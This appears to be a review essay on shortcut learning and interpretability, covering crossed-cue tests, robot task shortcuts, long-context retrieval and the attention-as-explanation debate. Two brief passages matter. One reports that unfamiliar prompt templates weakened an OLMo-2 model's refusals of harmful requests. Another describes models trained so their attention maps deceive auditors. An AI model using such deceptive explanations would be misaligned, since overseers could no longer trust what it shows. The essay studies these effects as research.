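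The five versions are more useful for distinguishing kinds of failure. A model that has memorised that Paris goes with France should answer correctly with every version and every template. One that has memorised whole prompts should succeed only with the exact wording. A model that relies on particular words should score high with the exact wording and synonyms but low with antonyms and random words, while one that relies on the template should score high with all four. On E-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-4-Maverick scored 84% with synonyms of its own templates and 81% with synonyms of foreign ones, and the other versions also differed little. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation. On Sentiment140, the model's accuracy with antonyms fell from 67% to 22%, so it doesn't fit one pattern across tasks.

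Of these models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on the two tasks, so Shaib and colleagues call their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They didn't test any models that reason at length before answering. They also report that unfamiliar templates made an OLMo-2 model less likely to refuse some harmful requests.

### What a robot is told

With robots, researchers can see directly which task a wrong action belongs to. In one simulated experiment by Gerigk and colleagues, a model learned two tasks with bowls, each filmed from a different viewpoint. The crossed episodes paired the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other.

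The researchers counted successes in these episodes and also calculated a shortcut rate, the percentage of crossed episodes in which the robot attempted the task that went with the viewpoint. They identified the attempted task by which bowl position the gripper was closer to when it first closed. With the largest difference in viewpoint, a model called π0 succeeded in none of the crossed episodes and had a shortcut rate of 99%. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, succeeded in only 10%, but its shortcut rate was 0%, so it failed for some other reason. The success rates alone would not have shown this difference between the models.

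Because the models were trained on the same demonstrations, the data alone can't explain the shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues looked for its origin by blocking the action part of each model from using the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. In early layers, the image pushed the model's internal state towards the task that matched the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the instruction largely corrected this in later layers, but in the models prone to the shortcut its effect was weak or in the wrong direction.

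Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier during training that tries to identify the task from the image features. Training adjusts the classifier to improve its guesses and adjusts the visual part of the model to make them worse. The visual signs of the task therefore keep shifting, and the instruction becomes a more dependable guide to which task the robot should do. The table gives the average results of three training runs for each model, before and after scrubbing.

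| Model | Crossed success | Shortcut rate | Ordinary success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10%, 73% | 0%, 0% | 62%, 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0%, 26% | 100%, 0% | 50%, 44% |
| π0 | 0%, 48% | 99%, 0% | 70%, 69% |
| π0.5 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 28% | 66%, 45% |

Scrubbing clearly worked on π0. With π0.5, it removed the shortcut in two of the three runs, but in the third the robot still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. SmolVLA improved greatly even though it had no shortcut to remove, so scrubbing must also help in some other way.

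The results were similar in a second simulator, where the cue was the background colour. In a test on a physical robot, the instruction was to put a cup on the left or the right. During training, the colour of the cup and a towel in the background both matched the instruction. One variant of SmolVLA followed these cues in every crossed trial before scrubbing and in none afterwards, and its success rate rose from 0% to 100%. This comparison used only one training run per condition.

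The strength of the scrubbing also has to suit each model and setting. Gerigk and colleagues chose it partly from results on crossed episodes, so the published improvements are probably somewhat inflated. A developer who doesn't know the cue couldn't choose the strength this way. All the experiments used only two tasks at a time.

### Which constraint matters

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) argues that the prominence of the distance leads models to overlook this unstated requirement.

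The car wash question is a crossed test because the short distance suggests walking, but washing the car requires driving it there. A model that answers "drive" may still just favour driving. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each question with a version in which the constraint doesn't apply, such as going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, when walking is fine. *BrainBench* (2026), where models averaged 40% on questions with unstated physical constraints, has no such counterparts, so its scores can't distinguish a model that recognises a constraint from one that defaults to the cautious answer.

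Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the option the constraint calls for when the constraint is active, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same option when the constraint has been removed. The selectivity is

$$S=p_A-p_R$$

A model that always says "drive" has a p_A of 100%, which looks perfect, but its selectivity is 0.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a very small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp in a question about carrying something. They kept only pairs for which at least four of five human raters agreed on each answer. Ten models answered every question seven times in July 2026. The table shows five of the models.

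| Model | Constraint active (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first when the constraint was active but fourth in selectivity, because it often applied constraints that weren't there. All ten models made this mistake more often than they overlooked a real constraint. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy overstates every model's ability. It also overstates the ability of the human raters, who did a little worse on the versions without the constraint too, so part of the difference may come from the questions. The raters' score is probably too high to be a fair baseline, since the researchers used the same ratings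 to choose the scenarios.

Models overlooked real constraints mainly when an object had to be at the destination, as a car must be at a car wash. The ten models averaged 73% correct in those scenarios, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such mistakes, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored 96%, and GPT-5.4 scored only 47%. Li and colleagues' claim that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem is therefore too general.

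A separate experiment varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The researchers compared how strongly seven open models favoured "walk" over "drive" as the next word:

$$s=\log p(\text{walk})-\log p(\text{drive})$$

They did this for both the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the distance is short. For each model, the two curves had similar shapes (correlations of at least 0.80), but the car-wash curve was lower by 2.0 to 10.1. Six models favoured walking to the car wash at 100 metres. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving, but it barely favoured walking even 10 metres for coffee, with a score of 0.9, so a small downward shift was enough to give the right answer for the car wash.

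Li and colleagues infer that the constraint has only a small influence on the decision, because a model governed by it would have a flat curve. This test is too strict, because even someone who understands that the car has to be there could be more confident about driving 100 kilometres than 10 metres, since the longer distance is a second reason to drive. Most of the curves showed a preference for walking at short distances, which is stronger evidence for their conclusion. The models had to answer immediately, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do after reasoning in writing.

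Results from a broader set of 500 questions, which 14 models answered in their own words, are further evidence that GPT-OSS-120B's success was partly luck. On questions where an object had to be at the destination, it was right only 32% of the time, the second-lowest score. Its preference for driving helped with the car wash question but evidently didn't reflect a general grasp of such constraints.

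Pairs are also useful for testing remedies. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score on the broader set by nine points. On the 100 pairs, the same instruction barely changed its accuracy with active constraints and made it apply absent constraints more often, so its selectivity fell by 0.04. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt in the main analysis produced a statistically reliable improvement, also of 0.04.

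Grading can introduce the same bias. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model a description of the active constraint, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without that constraint. It made no such errors when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### Unnatural inputs and other causes of failure

Crossed inputs are often strange, and a model may fail on them for that reason rather than because it relies on the cue. This objection has been most damaging to the well-known experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Convolutional networks tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people named the one that supplied the shape.

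The standard score for this experiment is the shape bias, n_s/(n_s + n_t), where n_s and n_t are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. It leaves out answers that match neither. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that when all the categories they had learned were allowed, convolutional networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters matched neither. When the researchers allowed only the categories used in the experiment, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias is 16% with all the categories and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and images.

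Many of the images also contain much more of one cue than the other. Kim and colleagues give the example of an image of a bear with the texture of a clock, in which the bear isn't visible. The texture usually covers the background as well as the object. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), researchers made the background white and then gradually restored it. A network's preference for texture rose steadily as they did so, which means the preference depends partly on how much texture the experimenters put in.

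Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppress one feature at a time instead of setting features against each other. A standard network, ResNet-50, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. Newer training methods raised the network's figure to 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture. Shuffled images are also unnatural, because every cut creates edges that no real object has.

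Suppressing a cue shows whether a model can classify reviews correctly without it, while a crossed test shows which source the model follows when the cue and the text conflict. For example, a model might follow the punctuation whenever a review has any and read the text only when it doesn't. If researchers delete the punctuation, the model's accuracy rises from 95% to 100%, which suggests that the punctuation never mattered. Yet the same model scores 0% on crossed reviews. Burgert and colleagues are right that a preference under conflict doesn't establish how much a model needs a feature, but a model can follow a cue that it doesn't need.

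One control that helps rule out confusion is to count the answers that match the cue separately from other errors, as Gerigk and colleagues did. A model with a shortcut should concentrate its errors on the answer that matches the cue, whereas a confused model should spread them over many outputs. With only two possible outputs, every error matches the cue, so the score must be clearly below chance to count as evidence of a shortcut. The networks in the texture experiment had many possible outputs and often gave answers that matched neither cue, which suggests that confusion was common.

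Another control is to make an equally odd change that shouldn't affect the answer. Li and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to some questions, such as one stating that the couch has a light grey cover, and accuracy changed by no more than about two points. When they instead added a clause of similar length stating that the couch was too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 points higher than with the irrelevant clause. The improvement therefore came from the clause's content rather than the mere presence of an extra clause.

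Human ratings help show whether an altered question still makes sense. Raters scored the naturalness of versions with an active constraint at about 4 out of 5, and versions without it at between 3.3 and 3.6. Li and colleagues had planned to require at least 4, but lowered the minimum to 3 because the original rule would have excluded every otherwise suitable scenario. The raters still chose the intended answer about 90% of the time when the constraint was absent, so the wording can't have been too confusing for people.

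In the broader set of questions, 19 scenarios came in three versions that varied the strength of the cue, for example by placing the destination very close or farther away. Average accuracy was 70% with the strongest cue, 76% with the middle one and 84% with the weakest. If odd wording were the main problem, accuracy would probably not rise as the cue got weaker.

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) introduced a last option, which is to train the model briefly on a few crossed examples. If the model then does well on both crossed and ordinary tests, its original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails the crossed test, the problem is in the model itself. If it improves on crossed examples but gets worse on ordinary ones, the two sets of data conflict. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found this third pattern in a language model trained on altered tables of facts.

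That pattern doesn't necessarily mean the model can't learn the content. In crossed reviews, an exclamation mark always goes with an unfavourable text, so a model trained only on these can learn to reverse the punctuation rule. It would then score 100% on crossed reviews and 5% on the ordinary test while ignoring the words. Training on equal numbers of crossed and matching reviews prevents this, because punctuation then doesn't predict whether a review is favourable.

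## Tests of finding a passage in a long document

When a model has to find one passage in a long document, the wording of the question can be a surface cue. The best-known test is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which dates from 2023. A tester inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. The tester then varies the length of the text and the position of the needle to see at which lengths and positions the model succeeds.

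*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) uses a version of the test that hides the needle among essays by the investor Paul Graham. The needle begins "The best thing to do in San Francisco is" and recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park. The question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" The needle contains nine of the question's ten words, eight of them in the same order. A simple search for those eight words would find the sentence, and printing it would answer the question. A language model can succeed in much the same way, by matching the words of the question to the same words in the text and copying what follows.

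The needle may also be unrelated to the surrounding text, which makes it easier to retrieve, as *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out. A high score therefore shows that a model can retrieve a sentence from a long text, but not that it could find a relevant passage that fits in with the rest of the text and uses different words from the question.

### Removing the shared words

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) uses needles and questions that have almost no words in common. In one item the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version replaces Dresden with Saxony, the German state that includes it. The haystacks are made of excerpts from books.

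The models all had a claimed context length of at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens most scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. GPT-4o did better than most, falling from 99.3% to 69.7%. The first three rows of the table come from this work, and the last two from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), which has newer scores for two small models.

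| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 87.5% | 84.9% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 89.2% | 81.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.5% | 72.1% | 59.5% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

The table does not indicate what the best systems of 2026 can do, because its three larger models date from 2024 and early 2025 and its two Qwen models are far smaller than those systems.

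To check that the lack of shared words caused the drop in accuracy, Modarressi and colleagues also asked directly about the fact in the needle, with questions such as "Which character lives next to the Semper Opera House?" Llama 3.3 70B still answered nearly all of these correctly at 32,000 tokens. In a separate test, they added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's key word, and accuracy fell further.

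Unlike the original, however, the direct question shares words with the needle and doesn't require the model to connect the opera house with Dresden. The high scores on short texts show that the larger models could make this connection, but doing so might be harder in a long text, even after they find the sentence. The comparison still shows that a good score on the direct question doesn't carry over to questions that use different words.

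Lack of knowledge can't explain all the failures of the small models either. The method in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* adjusts how a model encodes token positions, depending on the question. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. Changing the position encoding is unlikely to have taught the model new facts, such as where an opera house is.

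### Heads that copy

Researchers have also used needle tests to identify the attention heads that do the finding. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, give the standard definition of these retrieval heads, which comes from earlier work by Wu and colleagues. A head retrieves a token if it gives that token its largest attention weight at the moment when the model outputs the same token. Let k be the tokens of the needle and g_h the tokens that head h retrieves in one test. The head's retrieval score is the average share of the needle that it copies over a set of tests, T:

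$$\text{RetrievalScore}(h)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(g_h,k)\in T}\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies 10 tokens of a 20-token needle in every test scores 0.5. Heads that score above a threshold count as retrieval heads. Ma and Okazaki set the threshold at 0.1 for Llama-3.1 and 0.05 for Qwen3.

This score misses heads that help the model find the answer but don't copy it. In the item about Yuki, if each word is one token, the needle has nine tokens, including the right answer, "Yuki". A head that copies the name scores 1/9, or about 0.11. Suppose another head connects "Dresden" in the question with "Semper Opera House" in the text. The model could not answer without this head, but the head scores 0 because the model never outputs the words the head attends to.

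The score thus requires the attended word and the output word to be the same. The usual needle also shares words with the question, so a head can score well by copying whatever follows those words in the text. A high score therefore shows that a head copies a passage when matching words are enough to find it, and calling the high scorers "the heads that find information" overstates their role in the model. The formula shows that the score favors word matching, but not by how much. To measure that, researchers could switch off the high-scoring heads and compare how much performance drops on questions that share words with the needle and on questions that don't.

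Heads chosen in this way matter for other tasks, at least in one model. Ma and Okazaki switched off the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B to produce worse responses, then trained the intact model to prefer its normal ones. Its average score on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, rose from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens. The score for ranking passages by relevance rose from 13.7 to 18.2, while the score for simple recall barely changed. Switching off the same number of other heads instead raised the average only to 47.2. With Qwen3-8B, however, heads chosen at random worked slightly better than retrieval heads at 128,000 tokens.

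Needles with the same flaw also have practical uses. To save memory, some methods discard part of the keys and values that a model stores for a long text, and keep more of them for the heads that seem to retrieve. One such method identifies these heads using a question about the best thing to do in Beijing and a needle that begins "The best thing to do in Beijing is". *REAL* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses harder items. One asks which operating system comes installed on the cheaper of two laptops. The text gives both prices and both operating systems but never uses the word "cheaper".

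The laptop question still shares many words with the text, but it shares them equally with the sentences about each laptop, so matching words can't identify which laptop is meant. A test can therefore prevent word matching from finding the answer by giving the wrong passages the same words, instead of removing the shared words. Li and colleagues score a head by how much of its attention weight goes to the relevant statements rather than the misleading ones. This score doesn't require the head to copy anything, but it assumes that a head's attention weights show what the head contributes.

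### Hiding the needle from attention

Changing the weights tests more directly whether they matter. Michalak and Abreu did this in RecurrentGemma-2B, a hybrid model with 2 billion parameters. About two thirds of its layers are recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text in a fixed-size memory. The others are attention layers that can look back over 2,048 tokens. They used 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, with ten lengths and ten needle positions.

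A model first reads the whole prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. Michalak and Abreu could hide tokens from the attention layers at either stage by setting the attention weights on those tokens to zero.

| Visible while reading | Visible while answering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 50.3% |
| Everything | Everything except the needle | 3.7% |
| Everything | Only the needle | 85.7% |
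| Everything except the needle | Everything | 63.0% |
| Only the needle | Only the needle | 18.2% |

Hiding the needle (the passage to be found) while the model wrote its answer reduced the success rate to nearly zero. Hiding everything except the needle at the same stage removed far more tokens but raised the score, so masking in general did not cause the drop. The model therefore relied on direct attention to the needle as it wrote. Neither the recurrent layers nor any information other tokens had absorbed from the needle made up for the loss.

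The model did not have to find the needle to score 85.7%, because the mask hid both the essays and the question, leaving only the needle visible. Copying that text was enough for a high score. The figure may also be close to the maximum, given how far back the attention layers can look. If the ten lengths and positions were evenly spaced, only about four in five needles lay within the last 2,048 tokens of the prompt. The result suggests that the unmodified model lost many points because other text drew its attention away, not because it was unable to copy.

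The scoring also rewards copying. The percentages are average scores out of five points, and only the exact needle earns all five. "Have lunch in Dolores Park" would be a reasonable answer, but it would earn half a point. When the researchers gave every needle token the same weight during the answer, the score fell to 3.7%, as low as when they hid the needle. They had noticed that the weights at the start of the answer peaked on the token that the model had to write next. They suspected that this peak moves along the needle as the model writes, which would closely fit the definition of a retrieval head, but they didn't investigate further.

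The experiment is good evidence that RecurrentGemma-2B needs to attend to a sentence while reproducing it, at least when the sentence repeats the question's words. The researchers used one needle and one question, so the experiment doesn't show what the model relies on when the words differ or when it has to draw a conclusion from the passage.

Michalak and Abreu also switched off all the attention heads during the answer in this model, a 9-billion-parameter version and a larger hybrid called Jamba-Mini-1.6, and all three models scored zero. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on the attention layers. The result shows that these layers are necessary, but not that they are the only ones involved. Switching them off also gives the recurrent layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so the recurrent layers might contribute something in the intact model that they can't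 provide alone.

### Finding a passage without using it

A model can also find a passage and then ignore it when deciding. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with expressions that have both a familiar figurative meaning and a literal one. A document ends with the sentence "During the closing shift, Riley spilled the beans." In one version, it opens with a warehouse that stores sacks of beans, so Riley spilled actual beans. In the other, it opens with a team guarding confidential plans, so Riley revealed a secret. Up to 128,000 tokens of neutral text separate the opening from the last sentence.

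The model answers three separate questions about each case. One asks it to identify the opening scene, which shows whether it can recover the distant passage. Another asks what the expression means. The last also asks for the meaning but replaces the opening scene with an uninformative note, which reveals the model's default. The cases of interest are those where the default is wrong for the document. He and colleagues call the share of these that the model gets right with the scene present the override rate:

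$$\text{override rate}=\frac{\text{wrong by default, right with the scene}}{\text{wrong by default}}$$

A model that always follows its default has an override rate of 0, although it would get half of these paired cases right.

The researchers tested eight models on 50 English cases at seven distances. When the default meaning was wrong, every model identified the scene at least 98.9% of the time, but their override rates, meaning how often they chose the right meaning instead of the default, ranged from 80.6% to 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest override rate. In 175 such cases, it identified the scene 173 times and chose the right meaning 141 times. MiniMax-M3 had a gap of about nine points between its identification and override rates, which fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests.

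The errors followed the default. When the default was already right, adding the scene left the answer right at least 97.7% of the time, so the models weren't just confused by long documents. Two annotators chose the intended meaning in every English case, so the items were clear to people.

A model might behave differently in separate calls, so He and colleagues also put both questions into one prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro then identified the scene every time but got the meaning right in only 90% to 92% of cases. The gap was smaller or absent in the two other models tested this way. All models had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning for five of the eight, so some of these errors might disappear if the models could reason before answering.

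The override rates also combine all seven distances, including cases with no neutral text. They show that an accessible passage can fail to change a decision, but not that distance is the reason. Distance does seem to contribute, since DeepSeek V4 Pro scored at least 90% on both questions only with up to 512 tokens of neutral text. But adding neutral text both lengthens the document and moves the scene further away, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their main test doesn't separate the two effects.

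*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa so that models have to cite the needle as well as answer, in texts of up to a million characters. This catches correct answers that come with no supporting passage, but a model could still cite a needle that had no effect on its answer, just as DeepSeek V4 Pro could identify the scene and still ignore it. A variant with a second needle that contradicts general knowledge is more informative, because a model that uses the document should then answer differently from one that relies on what it already knows.

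### Competing passages

Long documents also tend to contain more passages that resemble the right one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separates the effect of these similar passages from the effect of length. Each text contains a target statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the prompt ends by asking for that code in the same words. The surrounding text is either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of similar statements, such as the code of another thing. The total length and the position of the target statement stay the same.

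The softmax function suggests why the content might matter more than the length. If s* is the attention score of the evidence and s_j the score of each other token, the weight on the evidence is

$$a^*=\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the evidence has an attention score of 8 and there are 1,000 neutral tokens with scores of 0, the evidence gets 75% of the attention weight. It would get 50% if there were a single other token that also scored 8 instead of the neutral tokens.

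Neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at least 96% up to 32,000 tokens, but only 11% to 21% when similar statements filled the same space. This also qualifies the results from NoLiMa, because even a very small model can find the evidence among 32,000 tokens if the question repeats the evidence's words and nothing else in the text matches.

Liu's description of the harmful statements as competition is somewhat misleading. Statements about other things hardly mattered in texts of up to 2,048 tokens, where accuracy stayed at 97% or more in all five models. Nearly all the loss of accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. Nothing in such a text shows which code is correct. The experimenter has labelled one of them as the evidence, but a model that outputs the other has also found a statement that answers the question.

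Part of the loss is therefore unavoidable. Liu measures the loss as the natural logarithm of how many times less probable the correct code becomes than in a short text. The texts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 rival codes on average, so a model that treated all the codes equally would have a loss of about 3.9. The median loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 4.76. A fairer test would mark one statement as the most recent, or as coming from a more reliable source, to give the model a reason to prefer it.

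Liu hid the neutral text from attention but left the position numbers unchanged, so the evidence stayed just as far from the question. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell to about 50%, although the same text did no harm when it was visible. The likely cause is the unfamiliar gap in the numbering. Researchers who mask part of an input therefore need to check whether the masking itself lowers accuracy. Michalak and Abreu's condition with only the needle visible happens to provide this check.

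Liu also recorded how much attention weight the evidence received from the eight heads that attended to it most in a short text. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss within each model, while the logarithm of the text's length explained 2% to 8%. But a contradictory statement would both draw attention away from the evidence and make the answer ambiguous, so low attention and high loss would occur together even if the weights had no effect. In texts without contradictions, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. Liu calls these findings predictive and not causal, since the study didn't change the weights to see whether the answers changed.

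## Attention weights and attention maps as evidence

People commonly explained why a model classified a text as it did by colouring each word according to its attention weight and taking the darkest words to be the reasons. In 2019, in a dispute over this practice, three groups of researchers changed models' attention weights to see what happened to the answers. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) notes that numerous studies still treat attention weights as signs of how much one token influences another, and that many visualisation tools encourage this.

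### The debate of 2019

Most of the models in the dispute were recurrent networks, not transformers. These networks read a text in both directions and produced a vector, called a hidden state, for each position. A single attention layer then gave each hidden state h_t a weight α_t, and the model based its prediction on the weighted sum:

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t\alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)\Big)$$

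Here θ is a list of learned numbers and σ turns a score into a probability. The right-hand side shows that the score is an attention-weighted average of the scores at individual positions.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

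They compared attention with the two kinds of attribution described earlier, gradients (how steeply the output changes) and leave-one-out scores (how much the output changes when a word is removed). They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the recurrent networks, the average correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, it was 0.37, so the two rankings put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The correlations were higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, in simpler networks that processed each word separately before the attention layer.

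Jain and Wallace tested the other expectation by changing only the attention weights and keeping the hidden states fixed. In one example, a network gave a film review a 1% probability of being positive, and its attention map suggested that the word "waste" was largely responsible. They then found a very different set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction at 1%. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. In every dataset, many texts had very different weights that barely changed the prediction. The main exception was identifying diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words were strong evidence of the disease and moving weight away from them did change positive predictions.

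The formula suggests how this could happen. A prediction of 1% corresponds to a score of about −4.6. If only the position of "waste" has that score and the others have a score of 0, moving all the weight to "was" raises the prediction to 50%. But a recurrent network can pass information from "waste" to neighbouring positions. If every position ends up with a score of −4.6, the prediction is 1% whatever the weights are. The network would still rely on "waste", and deleting it could change the answer, but the weights would be a poor guide to which word mattered.

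Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text while holding the rest of the network fixed. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so it isn't surprising that many combinations of 179 weights give the same single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the original one false.

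"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention by training networks with equal weights on every position. On two news datasets, the F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell by less than 0.01, so changing the weights on those datasets is weak evidence about attention in general. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

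They then trained a complete second network, the adversary, to copy the original network's predictions while giving weights as different as possible. Its training loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where TVD measures the difference between the two networks' predictions, KL the difference between their weights, and λ how strongly training rewards different weights. On another scale for the difference between weights, which runs from 0 to about 0.69, a network trained on IMDB only to copy the predictions differed from the original by 0.04. With λ at 0.001 the difference was 0.62, yet the adversary's F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original.

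This result counters the objection that no real model would have such weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it should make anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention weights hesitate. They base their case for attention on a further experiment instead, in which they gave the weights to a simple model that processed each word without its context, and trained it to classify the texts using those fixed weights. The table shows this model's F1 scores.

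| Task | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the recurrent network | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights helped a different model, so they were not arbitrary, but this doesn't establish that the original network relied on the highlighted words. The adversary classified IMDB reviews as well as the original network did, although its weights were a poor guide for the simple model. The usefulness of a set of weights to another model therefore doesn't show how the network that produced them reaches its answers.

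Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly by importance, regardless of which words the information came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. In their main models, the final attention layer weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Zeroing the largest weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one, but it changed the decision in at most 15% of texts.

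They also removed items in order of importance until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between positions, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Ranking by the attention weight multiplied by its gradient was often slightly better than ranking by the gradient alone. Later methods, including Grad-SAM, use the same combination. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM as setting negative gradients to zero before multiplying.

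The three studies support a limited use of attention weights. A large weight is a reason to test whether a hidden state matters, and it is better evidence when that state contains little information from other positions. Changes in training can strengthen the connection between a state's weight and its importance. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) added masked language modelling, in which a network predicts words hidden from it, to the training of a recurrent network. Shuffling the weights then reduced the network's score on SST by 15.6 points, compared with 5.0 for the ordinary network, and adversarial weights were harder to find.

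The evidence against attention also comes mostly from classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and natural language inference, but the method did not produce different weights. Transformers add a further complication because every layer mixes information between positions, so a position in a late layer may contain little information about the word that a map displays there.

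Even where attention weights are normally informative, a developer can make them misleading. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models whose actual weights could deceive an auditor, and people found their attention maps more believable than those from Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversary. To find out whether a model uses a forbidden word, an auditor therefore needs to change the word, not just look up its weight.

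### When the weights contain the answer

Attention weights can mislead even when no one intends them to. An attention map is supposed to show which parts of a text supplied the information for a prediction, but the network calculates the weights from the whole text, so the pattern of weights can itself carry information. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls this a combinatorial shortcut.

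In an extreme example, an attention layer highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, whatever the words mean. The later part of the network can then classify texts accurately just by checking which end is highlighted, but someone reading the attention map would think the model had based its decision on a word such as "the".

Bai and colleagues argue that the sum of the weighted vectors can still contain information about the positions they came from, because many networks add position information to each vector and because different words tend to occur at the start and end of a text.

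Their causal argument begins with a definition of an ideal explanation. Let x be the text, y its label and m a mask, meaning a set of weights that determines how much of each word remains visible. The ideal mask leaves visible the parts that best predict the label:

$$m^{*}=\arg\min_m\mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}(Y\mid x\odot m),\,y\big)$$

Here ⊙ multiplies each word's vector by its weight, 𝔼 is the expected label given what remains visible, and 𝓛 is the prediction error. Finding the best mask requires an unbiased estimate of that expectation, which the part of the network after the attention layer has to learn.

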